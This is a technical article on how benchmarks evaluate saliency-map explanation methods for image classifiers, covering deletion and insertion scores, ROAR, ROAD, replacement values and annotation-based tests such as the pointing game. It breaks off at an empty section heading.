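# Benchmarks for explanation methods of image classifiers, and the choice of test images

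## What a benchmark of explanation methods measures

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "boat", "horse" and "aeroplane". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why the network classified a given photograph as a boat. An explanation method takes a classifier and an image and reports what in the image the output depended on. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often disagree. To compare them, researchers build benchmarks that run every method on the same classifier and test images, score each explanation, and average the scores.

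### From pixels to confidence

An image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels that makes about 150,000 numbers. The network transforms them layer by layer, and its last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

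$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Logits of 4 for "boat", 2 for "aeroplane" and 0 for "horse" give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The classifier predicts "boat", the class with the largest probability. Its confidence in a class is the probability it assigns to that class. When no class is named, confidence refers to the predicted class, so here it is 0.867. The formula does not guarantee that a confident prediction is correct.

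### How the main methods compute a map

The most common explanation for an image is a saliency map, which scores every pixel or region by its importance to the output for one class, called the target class. Papers usually show the map as a heatmap over the image. All the methods below except Extremal Perturbation appear in the tutorial by Gomez and Mouchère (2023), *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*.

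**Gradients.** The simplest map is the derivative of the target-class score with respect to each pixel: how much would the score move if this pixel changed slightly? Such maps tend to be noisy. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference image $x'$, often plain black, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the reference to the real image $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

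The values $\phi_i$ sum to the difference between the image's score and the reference's score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from the same broad family, passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs that contributed.

**Grad-CAM.** The last convolutional layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map using the gradient of the target-class score, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is smooth and blurry because the grid may have only 7 by 7 cells.

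**Perturbation methods** alter the image and measure how the output changes. RISE covers random parts of the image, records the target-class score each time, and rates each region by how far the score drops on average when the mask hides it. It needs no access to the inside of the classifier, but it is slow, taking 8,000 runs of the classifier per image for a standard network, according to Gomez and Mouchère. Instead of using random masks, Extremal Perturbation fixes an area, say a tenth of the image, and searches for the smooth mask of that size that keeps the target-class score as high as possible. The search follows the gradient of that score with respect to the mask, so it needs access to the inside of the network.

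**Attention.** A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them together with one extra element, the classification token, from which it computes the class scores. Attention weights in each layer set how much each element draws on each of the others. In the last layer, the weights from the classification token to the patches form a map. The network computes these weights before any class score, so the raw attention map is the same for every target class. Later versions combine attention with a signal passed back from one class score.

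Each of these procedures involves choices that affect its explanations, such as the reference image in Integrated Gradients or the kind of mask in RISE. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between methods to such choices, which users seldom see. The paper cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A value of 1 would mean the same ordering of features, and 0 no relation.) Anyone who wants to use a saliency map therefore needs a reason to choose one method over another.

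### Faithful, plausible, useful

"Which map is better?" can mean at least three things.

A benchmark of explanation methods can measure which map is more faithful, meaning which one better identifies what the classifier's output depended on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing whose terms are now also used for images, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper points out that an explanation can have either property without the other.

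A benchmark can also measure which map agrees better with human annotation. This is the usual way to measure plausibility. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure how closely the highlighted parts resemble those that people marked. For images, the marks are boxes or outlines drawn around the object.

A benchmark can also measure which map helps a person do a task, such as predicting what the classifier will do next. Gomez and Mouchère describe an experiment in which Alqaraawi and colleagues showed participants examples of a classifier's correct and incorrect decisions, some with saliency maps and some without. Participants then predicted whether the classifier would recognise the class in a new image. The maps improved their predictions by a statistically significant but small amount.

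Two classifiers can recognise a class about equally well while relying on different parts of the image. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small image patches and feeds the summary to a linear model. On the "boat" class of the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, average precision was 77.20% for the network and 70.88% for the Fisher vector model, though on "sheep" the gap was almost 25 points. The LRP maps for "boat" placed most of the relevance on the boat for the network and on the water underneath for the Fisher vector model.

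Suppose the Fisher vector model relies on the water to recognize boats. A map that highlights the water is then faithful, but it fails the annotation test because the annotator drew the box around the boat. A map that highlights the hull would pass that test even though it misdescribes the classifier. Whether the water map is useful depends on the task. It would help someone guess that the classifier will miss a boat in a dry dock, but it wouldn't help someone find the boat in the picture.

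The evidence that the model relies on the water is itself a saliency map, so the argument would be circular without an outside check. Bach and colleagues scrambled image regions in the order given by the LRP maps and found that the classifier's score fell faster than with random orders. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) gave both classifiers a picture of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat" in the network, while the Fisher vector model scored the picture strongly against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane".

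One shipwreck is weak evidence, but the same paper has a better experiment on the horse class. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset carried a copyright tag, and the Fisher vector model's maps for "horse" highlighted the tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model predicted "horse". These changes in the output confirm the map without relying on what looks sensible.

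The boat case also illustrates Gomez and Mouchère's observation that a test against annotated objects grades the classifier along with the explanation. A faithful map gets a low score if the classifier wrongly relies on other parts of the image. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, similarly note that people who judge maps by eye cannot tell whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault when a map looks odd. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to the common practice of calling an image explanation good when it selects the "correct" region, whether or not the classifier used that region.

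Annotation is still useful if there is independent reason to think that the classifier uses the object, because a map that misses the object is then suspect. Without such a reason, agreement with the annotation is evidence only about the map's plausibility.

Faithfulness cannot be measured directly, because nobody has a list of the pixels that a large network used. Every faithfulness score is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions. A recent thesis on language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes validating these proxies as an open problem, and the same difficulty applies to images.

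### The choices in every benchmark

Rawal and colleagues give a compact definition of a benchmark, written for tables of data with two possible outputs. It consists of a dataset, a model, an explanation method and a quality score averaged over the dataset. An image classifier has many classes, so the target class needs a place in the formula as well:

$$Q(E) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q\big(x_i,\, f,\, c_i,\, E(x_i, f, c_i)\big)$$

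Here $E$ is the explanation method, $f$ the classifier, $x_i$ one of $n$ test images, $c_i$ the target class for that image, and $q$ the score of a single map. The designer of the benchmark has to choose all of these except $E$, and also has to decide whether to average the scores. Published comparisons make different choices. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares 18 earlier studies and reports that some methods, including Grad-CAM, received contradictory evaluations depending on the set-up.

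**The classifier.** A benchmark result applies to a method used with a particular classifier. The choice of classifier also limits which methods can be tested. Klein and colleagues tested 17 methods, three of which were based on attention and could run only on transformers. Their image classifiers were two convolutional networks and one transformer.

Klein and colleagues took their test images from ImageNet (everyday photographs), a set of retinal scans and a set of aerial views. Many other studies use a single dataset, and often only a sample of it.

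The target class of an explanation is usually either the class that the classifier predicts or the true class. The two differ only on misclassified images, where a map for the predicted class explains the classifier's mistake and a map for the true class explains the score of a class it didn't choose. Tests that compare maps with annotations tend to use the true class, since that is the object inside the annotated box. The choice matters more on harder images because the classifier gets more of them wrong.

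Sarpong and Commey define the explained quantity as the logit of the target class, while many scores track its probability. The probability of "boat" can fall even if the boat logit stays the same, because the logit for "aeroplane" rose.

Deletion and insertion scores measure how the classifier's confidence changes as the most salient pixels are removed from an image or restored to an empty one. The pointing game checks whether the most salient pixel falls on the annotated object. Klein and colleagues used 20 scores, grouped by whether they measure faithfulness, stability under small changes, or simplicity, and tested whether the scores within a group agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. The scores did so in a large majority of cases for some methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including Score-CAM and DeepLIFT. *Classification Metrics for Image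 Explanations* (2024) reports a similar result on a smaller scale, with different scores usually producing different rankings and no method doing well on all of them.

The most common way to combine scores across images is the plain mean, which a few extreme values can dominate. Klein and colleagues instead take the median score for each combination of dataset and classifier, average those medians, and then rank the methods. This is more robust, but less suited to studying difficulty. If a method works well on nine images in ten and fails badly on the tenth, the failure changes the mean but hardly moves the median. Sometimes neither rule separates the methods. Gomez and Mouchère compared methods on 100 random test images and declined to mark a winner on faithfulness because the scores varied so much from image to image.

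### Why the images matter

That variation would be harmless if all the methods' scores rose and fell together from image to image, so that their order stayed the same. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, and computed maps with four explanation methods and with an edge detector, which ignores the classifier. They ranked the maps for each image by faithfulness score and measured the consistency of the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when every image gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings are random. They concluded that the scores can be unreliable for single images, and that rankings of methods based on them can be untrustworthy. The size of the problem may well differ for networks larger than this one, which had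 86% accuracy, but the arithmetic behind it is general.

Take two methods and a test set with easy and hard images (the numbers are invented). Method A averages 0.70 on the easy images and 0.40 on the hard ones. Method B averages 0.66 and 0.50. If a fifth of the images are hard, A comes out ahead, 0.640 to 0.628. If half of them are hard, B wins by 0.58 to 0.55. Neither method has changed, and neither has the classifier or the score. In general, with a share $h$ of hard images, A's lead over B is

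$$Q_A - Q_B = (1-h)\,d_{\text{easy}} + h\,d_{\text{hard}}$$

where $d_{\text{easy}}$ and $d_{\text{hard}}$ are A's leads on the two kinds of image. With the numbers above the lead passes to B once hard images make up more than two sevenths of the set, about 29%. A reversal of this kind can happen only if the two leads have opposite signs. If A is better on both kinds of image, no mixture of them will put B in front.

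A designer can change $h$ unintentionally. Keeping only correctly classified images lowers it, and so does keeping only those classified with high confidence. The published average merges the two leads into one number, so a reader can't tell from it whether the order would survive a different mixture. That requires separate scores for easy and hard images. Computing those scores requires choosing a difficulty measure, which is a rule that gives each image a number for how hard it is to classify.

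## Scoring a saliency map by removing and restoring pixels

Averaging easy and hard images separately requires a score for each image. The most popular faithfulness scores are deletion, which removes pixels, and insertion, which restores them. If a saliency map highlights the pixels that matter, the classifier's confidence should drop early in deletion and recover early in insertion.

### Deletion and insertion

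The usual form of both scores comes from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), the paper that introduced the explanation method of the same name. Deletion works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the full image and record the probability $h_0$ of the target class, here the predicted class.
2. Sort the pixels from most to least salient.
3. Set the next batch of pixels in that order to zero, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
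4. Repeat until the whole image is blank, which takes $n$ steps.
5. Plot probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

With straight lines between the recorded points, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{h_{k-1}+h_k}{2}$$

A low deletion area is good. Insertion uses the same formula but starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most salient first. A high insertion area is therefore good. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network), Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727 for RISE, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

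Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how the saliency values rank the pixels. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) rescaled one map to produce versions whose highlighted area ranged from broad to small, while keeping the order of the pixels the same. All the versions had identical scores. A large visible difference between two heatmaps may therefore have no effect on the benchmark.

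Deletion and insertion also tend to favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the coarseness of one method's maps and scored them on 1,000 ImageNet images. Sharper maps did better on deletion, and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper explains that a spread-out map adds secondary information from across the picture, which helps when starting from a blank image. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image.

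### Average Drop, Average Increase and Fake-CAM

Two cheaper scores need only one altered image each. They come from the work of Chattopadhay and colleagues on Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. The benchmark multiplies the image by its saliency map, so that pixels with low salience go dark, and compares the classifier's confidence $o_i$ on the result with its confidence $y_i$ on the full image:

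$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\max(0,\;y_i-o_i)}{y_i}$$

$$\text{Average Increase} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i<o_i\,]$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, and the bold 1 equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Average Drop is the mean percentage of confidence lost, so lower is better. Average Increase is the percentage of images on which the classifier is more confident when given only the salient part, so higher is better.

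Neither formula penalizes a map for keeping the whole image. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues exploited this with a deliberately meaningless method called Fake-CAM, whose map is 1 everywhere except for the top-left pixel, which is 0. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best genuine method, and 66.42% for Grad-CAM. Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks tested. It also had the best Average Increase on four of them, although Poppi and colleagues claim all six in the text.

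Deletion correctly ranked Fake-CAM last on all six networks. Insertion was less reliable. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 35.70%, ahead of three of the five genuine methods, including Grad-CAM at 19.56%. Nearly all the values in a Fake-CAM map are tied, so its pixel order is practically arbitrary. Either Grad-CAM was worse than an arbitrary order on that network or the insertion score was misleading there, and these scores alone are not enough to determine which.

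Poppi and colleagues propose combining Average Drop with measures of how much of the image the map highlights and how little the map changes when the method runs again on the masked image. Fake-CAM scores almost zero on this combined metric. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) object that a map with few highlighted pixels is not always the best, and that an empty map would be ideal by the size criterion. The objection seems right for a classifier that uses the whole scene, since a faithful map would have to be large.

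### How starting confidence enters the score

Suppose that a benchmark removes pixels in steps of 25% and that confidence in the target class falls as follows on two images (the numbers are invented):

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, image A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Confidence, image B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The two deletion areas are

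$$\text{A: } 0.25\times(0.475+0.40+0.10+0.05+0)=0.256$$

$$\text{B: } 0.25\times(0.15+0.28+0.20+0.10+0)=0.183$$

A smaller area is better, so the map for B scores better, but its area is smaller because its curve starts low. Removing the first quarter of the pixels reduced the classifier's confidence by more than half on A and by only a fifteenth on B. Dividing each area by the starting confidence gives 0.270 for A and 0.608 for B, which makes the map for A score better.

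The effect is large enough to conceal that a map is useless. If confidence on B had stayed at 0.30 until only a quarter of the pixels remained and then dropped to zero, the raw area would have been 0.263, barely worse than A's. Insertion has the opposite bias because its curve ends at the confidence on the full image, so images with low confidence tend to get low scores, which are bad for insertion.

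The results of Petsiuk and colleagues fit this pattern. They write that the values are better for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16 because ResNet-50 is the better classifier. This is true of the insertion scores, but all four explanation methods they compared had better deletion scores on VGG-16. Lower confidence in VGG-16 would be enough to produce both results, whatever the quality of the maps.

When a benchmark runs several methods on the same image, they all start from the same classifier confidence, so dividing by it can't change their order on that image, though it can change their order on average across images. Suppose method M beats method N by 0.05 on image A, and N beats M by 0.03 on image B. M has the better raw average. After division, M leads by 0.053 on A and N leads by 0.100 on B, so N has the better average. A raw average gives more weight to images on which the classifier was initially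 confident, and division removes that weighting. Whether to divide therefore matters most when a test set contains many low-confidence images.

Published practice varies:

- Petsiuk and colleagues use the raw probability, and so do Nieradzik and colleagues for their deletion and insertion curves.
- Gomez and colleagues divide each deletion curve by its maximum. They present this as part of the original procedure, but the algorithm in the RISE paper has no such step. The maximum equals the starting confidence only if confidence never rises above its starting level while pixels disappear.
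- Average Drop, as Poppi and colleagues define it, divides by the starting confidence. Nieradzik and colleagues give a formula for Average Drop without the division, so two papers can report different quantities under that name.

Division can also distort the mean when the starting score is low. If the target class starts at 0.02 and a stray artefact raises it to 0.05, the divided curve jumps to 2.5, and a handful of such images can dominate the mean. It is safer to compute the scores with and without division and check whether the ranking of the methods changes.

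### The damage done by removal

A fall in the classifier's confidence after pixels are removed supports the saliency map only if it results from losing the information in those pixels. The fall may also result from the damage itself, because a photograph with blacked-out regions is unlike the images in the training data.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network can lose because pictures with pixels removed look unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the pictures, and most of the original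 network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of its input.

Gomez and colleagues looked for the same problem in the network's internal representations. They plotted the representations of bird photographs during deletion and compared them with those of 500 intact test images. With 40% of the image masked, the representations were already far from the intact ones. Representations of blurred images also moved away, though apparently less far.

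Petsiuk and colleagues point out that the replacement value can mislead the classifier. If a benchmark restores an oval patch to a plain canvas, for example, the classifier may label it a balloon. They chose a blurred canvas for the standard insertion score to avoid such sharp outlines. For the standard deletion score, they kept a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

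### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), which lets a network adapt to images with missing pixels. ROAR first computes a saliency map for every training and test image. It then replaces the most salient 10% of the pixels with the mean colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. It does the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. If accuracy falls steeply, the explanation method found information that the new network couldn't replace from the rest of the image.

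An artificial dataset shows why retraining can help. Only 4 of its 16 features were informative, and the researchers removed the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this order look like a good one, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features.

On photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient method that blocks negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than random scores. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random scores. Both compute 15 maps from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared maps, while VarGrad takes the variance of the maps.

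ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered datasets, including versions for a reverse test that keeps the salient pixels, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs to compare eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats. That was too many for ImageNet, so the paper reports ROAR only on the tiny CIFAR-10 images. ROAR is also awkward for studying difficulty because it gives an accuracy for a whole test set, not a graded score for each image.

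ROAR also has a conceptual problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, in that it tests a retrained network rather than the one the maps explain. Suppose the original classifier recognises boats by the hull. A faithful map highlights the hull, so ROAR removes it, but the new network learns to recognise boats by the sail and accuracy barely falls. ROAR then gives a correct explanation a poor score. Hooker and colleagues argue that testing several removal levels would reveal such redundancy, because accuracy would drop suddenly at the higher levels, but this works only if the removal eventually reaches every substitute feature.

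Retraining creates another flaw, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted this early on. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much information these positions carry. They trained a network on only the black-and-white masks that mark which CIFAR-10 pixels a method selected. For one method it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. They illustrate the consequence with a task where the class is the side of the image that an object is on. Removing the pixels that a good map selects leaves a hole on that side. The retrained network can infer the class from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score.

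### Filling the holes less visibly

Rong and colleagues responded with remove and debias (ROAD), which makes the holes harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations depend on one another, so the program solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to detect the averaging.

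To test the new fill, the researchers ranked eight explanation methods twice, once removing the most salient pixels first and once the least salient. A sound test should give similar rankings both times. With a constant fill and retraining, the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (rank correlation -0.01). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also became very similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so ROAD drops the retraining. Scoring one method then took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. These figures are for CIFAR-10, and the paper reports supporting results on larger photographs of food.

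A correlation of 0.61 still leaves considerable disagreement. As Rong and colleagues say, some of it may be legitimate, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

Neither ROAR nor ROAD removes the influence of the mask's shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo smoothed finished saliency maps without using the image or the classifier. Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and the ROAD result in 78. The data processing inequality, a theorem, implies that such smoothing can't add information about the classifier. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score alone is not evidence that a map is more informative.

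That argument has a gap, because smoothing a noisy measurement can bring it closer to the truth without adding information, so some of the blurred maps may have been better. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by comparing two kinds of random removal on bird photographs. Removing half the pixels in scattered positions left the retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same total area left it with 28%. Neither pattern contains information about the classifier, so the whole difference comes from the shape of the removed area.

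This casts some doubt on ROAR's negative results for gradient methods. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two top-scoring methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. The top two may be more faithful, but leaving compact holes would have raised their scores either way.

### Which replacement value?

If retraining takes too much compute, benchmark designers have to choose a replacement value for the removed pixels. In *Back to the Baseline* (dated June 2024, released December 2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues scored more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 replacements, including zero, the mean, noise, shuffled pixels and filtered versions of the image. The deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement, and they saw the same instability on a vision transformer.

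Even in a linear model with two pixels, the choice of replacement can change which pixel matters more. For example, suppose the output is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the image has $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by 0.2 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second, so the second matters more. Adding the same amount of noise $\xi$ to a pixel changes the output by $2\xi$ for the first and $\xi$ for the second, so the first matters more. Picard and colleagues prove the general result for linear models. With zero as the replacement, Integrated Gradients, RISE, occlusion (covering one region at a time) and the gradient multiplied by the input get the best possible deletion scores. With uniform noise, the best possible scores go to plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

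As an alternative to blanking pixels, Nieradzik and colleagues propose an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed from the classifier's gradient to alter its decision. This keeps the picture close to the original, and SmoothGrad scored best in their comparison of 16 methods. But by the same arithmetic, if an attack on a linear model shifts every pixel by the same small amount, each pixel's effect is proportional to the size of its gradient, so the test would favour gradient maps from the start. Real networks aren't linear, so this is a reason to be cautious about SmoothGrad's result but doesn't refute it.

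Insertion rankings looked much more stable than deletion rankings in the study by Picard and colleagues, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, as measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training distribution. A stable insertion ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles unfamiliar images more than which explanation is faithful.

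Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. They found that existing replacements that removed more information produced images less like the training images. Realistic inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap, doesn't solve the problem. For example, a classifier can recognise huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, the benchmark removes it, and the generative model paints more snow into the gap. The classifier's confidence stays high, so the faithful map scores poorly. ROAD's fill has a milder form of the same weakness, since it also uses the surrounding pixels.

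One proposed replacement is an artificial image that drives activity to zero in the layer before the class scores. In the paper that proposed it, this image gave a better trade-off than the other replacements tested. However, it has to be optimised separately for each network, and the optimisation may not find the best such image.

### A medical example from 2026

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) evaluated seven saliency methods on breast MRI scans. The classifier, built on a vision transformer, sorted scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and the maps were scored on 116 test samples. For the methods that produce a separate map for each class, the study compared four ways of removing a patch: a black value, a white value, the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking. Attention masking leaves the pixels unchanged but excludes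 the patch from the transformer's attention calculation, so the patch contributes nothing to the result.

| Removal strategy | Range of deletion scores | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Black value | 0.346 to 0.358 | 0.355 |
| White value | 0.332 to 0.383 | 0.409 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.323 to 0.388 | 0.476 |
| Attention masking | 0.336 to 0.417 | 0.512 |

The table covers five of the seven methods, one of them in two versions. With black patches the methods are indistinguishable from a random order. With attention masking every one of them is clearly better than random. (The paper gives two sets of attention-masking scores for one method, GMAR, 0.412 and about 0.446, but both are below the random score.)

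Poolpol and colleagues attribute the failure of black patches to the unnatural images they create. The "black" value was well below any intensity in the test scans. The scores support this explanation. The study averages over three classes, and a classifier that gave the same output for every image would score exactly one third. A random order with black patches scored 0.355, which suggests that the first few patches were enough to break the classifier. Replacement with the lowest intensity in the scan also alters pixels, yet it separated the methods from a random order quite well, so the main problem seems to be the extreme replacement value.

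The study is less convincing on which method is best. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, a transformer method that combines attention with gradients, switched ranks depending on the removal strategy, but their scores differed by at most 0.01 and the confidence intervals overlapped. The classifier labeled only 57% of the test samples correctly, and the researchers leave open whether their ranking would hold for a stronger one.

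A deletion score tracks the model's confidence in one class, which puts maps that are the same for every class, such as plain attention maps, at a disadvantage. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 of plain last-layer attention. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from its maps being class-specific. The researchers recommend comparing class-specific maps separately from those that are the same for every class. They also regard attention masking as the most principled way to remove a patch, but it works only on transformers, so a benchmark for convolutional networks still has to choose what to replace the removed pixels with.

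## Scoring a saliency map against a known answer

Much of the trouble with deletion and insertion comes from having to replace pixels. A benchmark can avoid this by comparing the saliency map with a known answer, a set of pixels that the map should highlight. People can supply the answer by marking the object in each image. Researchers can also plant a ground truth by constructing the data or the classifier so that only certain pixels can matter.

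### Human annotation as the answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the simplest of these comparisons, the pointing game. The explanation method computes a map for an object category that appears in the image. If the most salient pixel falls on an annotated object of that category, or within 15 pixels of one, the test counts a hit. Otherwise it counts a miss. The accuracy for one category is

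$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

and the overall score is the mean over all categories. The category comes from the annotation, so the classifier need not have recognised the object.

The pointing game looks at a single pixel. Intersection over union (IoU) takes account of the whole highlighted area. The benchmark keeps the pixels whose salience exceeds a threshold as a region $B$ and compares it with the annotated region $A$:

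$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two regions of 100 pixels that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33.

Weakly supervised localisation uses IoU to test whether a classifier that learned only from class labels can also locate objects. Zhang and colleagues drew the tightest box around the pixels above the threshold and required an IoU of 0.5 with the annotated box. Their results for GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network, show how much the choice of test matters:

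| Method | Pointing game, VOC 2007 | Pointing game, COCO | Localisation error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5% | 27.7% | – |
| Gradient | 79.3% | 42.6% | 41.6% |
| LRP | 72.8% | 40.2% | 57.8% |
| CAM (forerunner of Grad-CAM) | 80.8% | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3% | 43.6% | 38.7% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1% | 53.8% | 57.0% |

Excitation Backprop, the paper's own method, passes the class signal backwards through positive connections only. The contrastive version subtracts a map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". This version scored highest in the pointing game on both datasets but close to last on localisation. It tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for a hit but makes the box too small.

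The first row is a control map that always points at the centre of the image, regardless of the classifier. It succeeds on more than two thirds of the VOC cases, presumably because photographers put their subject in the centre. LRP was only three points better, and on another network it was slightly worse than the control.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, assembled a larger suite of this kind, with eight datasets of 361 to 17,654 images. People marked the relevant pixels in four of them, which cover gender, natural and urban scenes, lung nodules and pancreatic tumours. The luggage X-rays have boxes from security inspectors, and the datasets of pets, actions and everyday objects use the outline of the foreground. The researchers ran six explanation methods on ResNet-18 and VGG-19 and scored them with mean IoU, the pointing game and insertion. They also scored the attention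 maps of a vision transformer.

The two annotation scores often rank the methods differently in this suite too. On the gender dataset with ResNet-18, Integrated Gradients had the highest mean IoU of the six methods (0.344) and the lowest pointing-game score (0.214). On the luggage scans, Grad-CAM had the lowest mean IoU (0.124) and the highest pointing-game score (0.698). According to the paper's text, Grad-CAM did better on the two medical datasets, but in the paper's tables it had the lowest mean IoU on both, with either network.

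Saliency-Bench has no control map, which makes its scores hard to interpret. On everyday objects from VOC 2012, its six methods scored between 22% and 33% in the pointing game with ResNet-18. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on VOC 2007. The two results use different images, and the outlines in Saliency-Bench are harder to hit than the boxes in VOC 2007, but the gap is large enough that anyone using the suite should add the centre point as a check.

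### What a miss can mean

As in the boat example, an annotation test can penalise a faithful map when the classifier relies on context. This may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' original pointing game, where a map for "sink" peaked on the faucet and one for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. They attribute these misses to the objects often appearing together.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) point out in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* that a classifier can achieve high accuracy by relying on things that tend to accompany the object, such as the hitter and the glove in photographs of a baseball bat.

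The problem remains even when researchers run every method on the same classifier. If the classifier relies on context, a faithful method loses points and a method that highlights any prominent object gains them, so the benchmark can rank the less faithful method higher. To prevent this, researchers need to know what the classifier used, and they can find out by planting ground truth in one of several ways.

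### Image grids with disconnected cells

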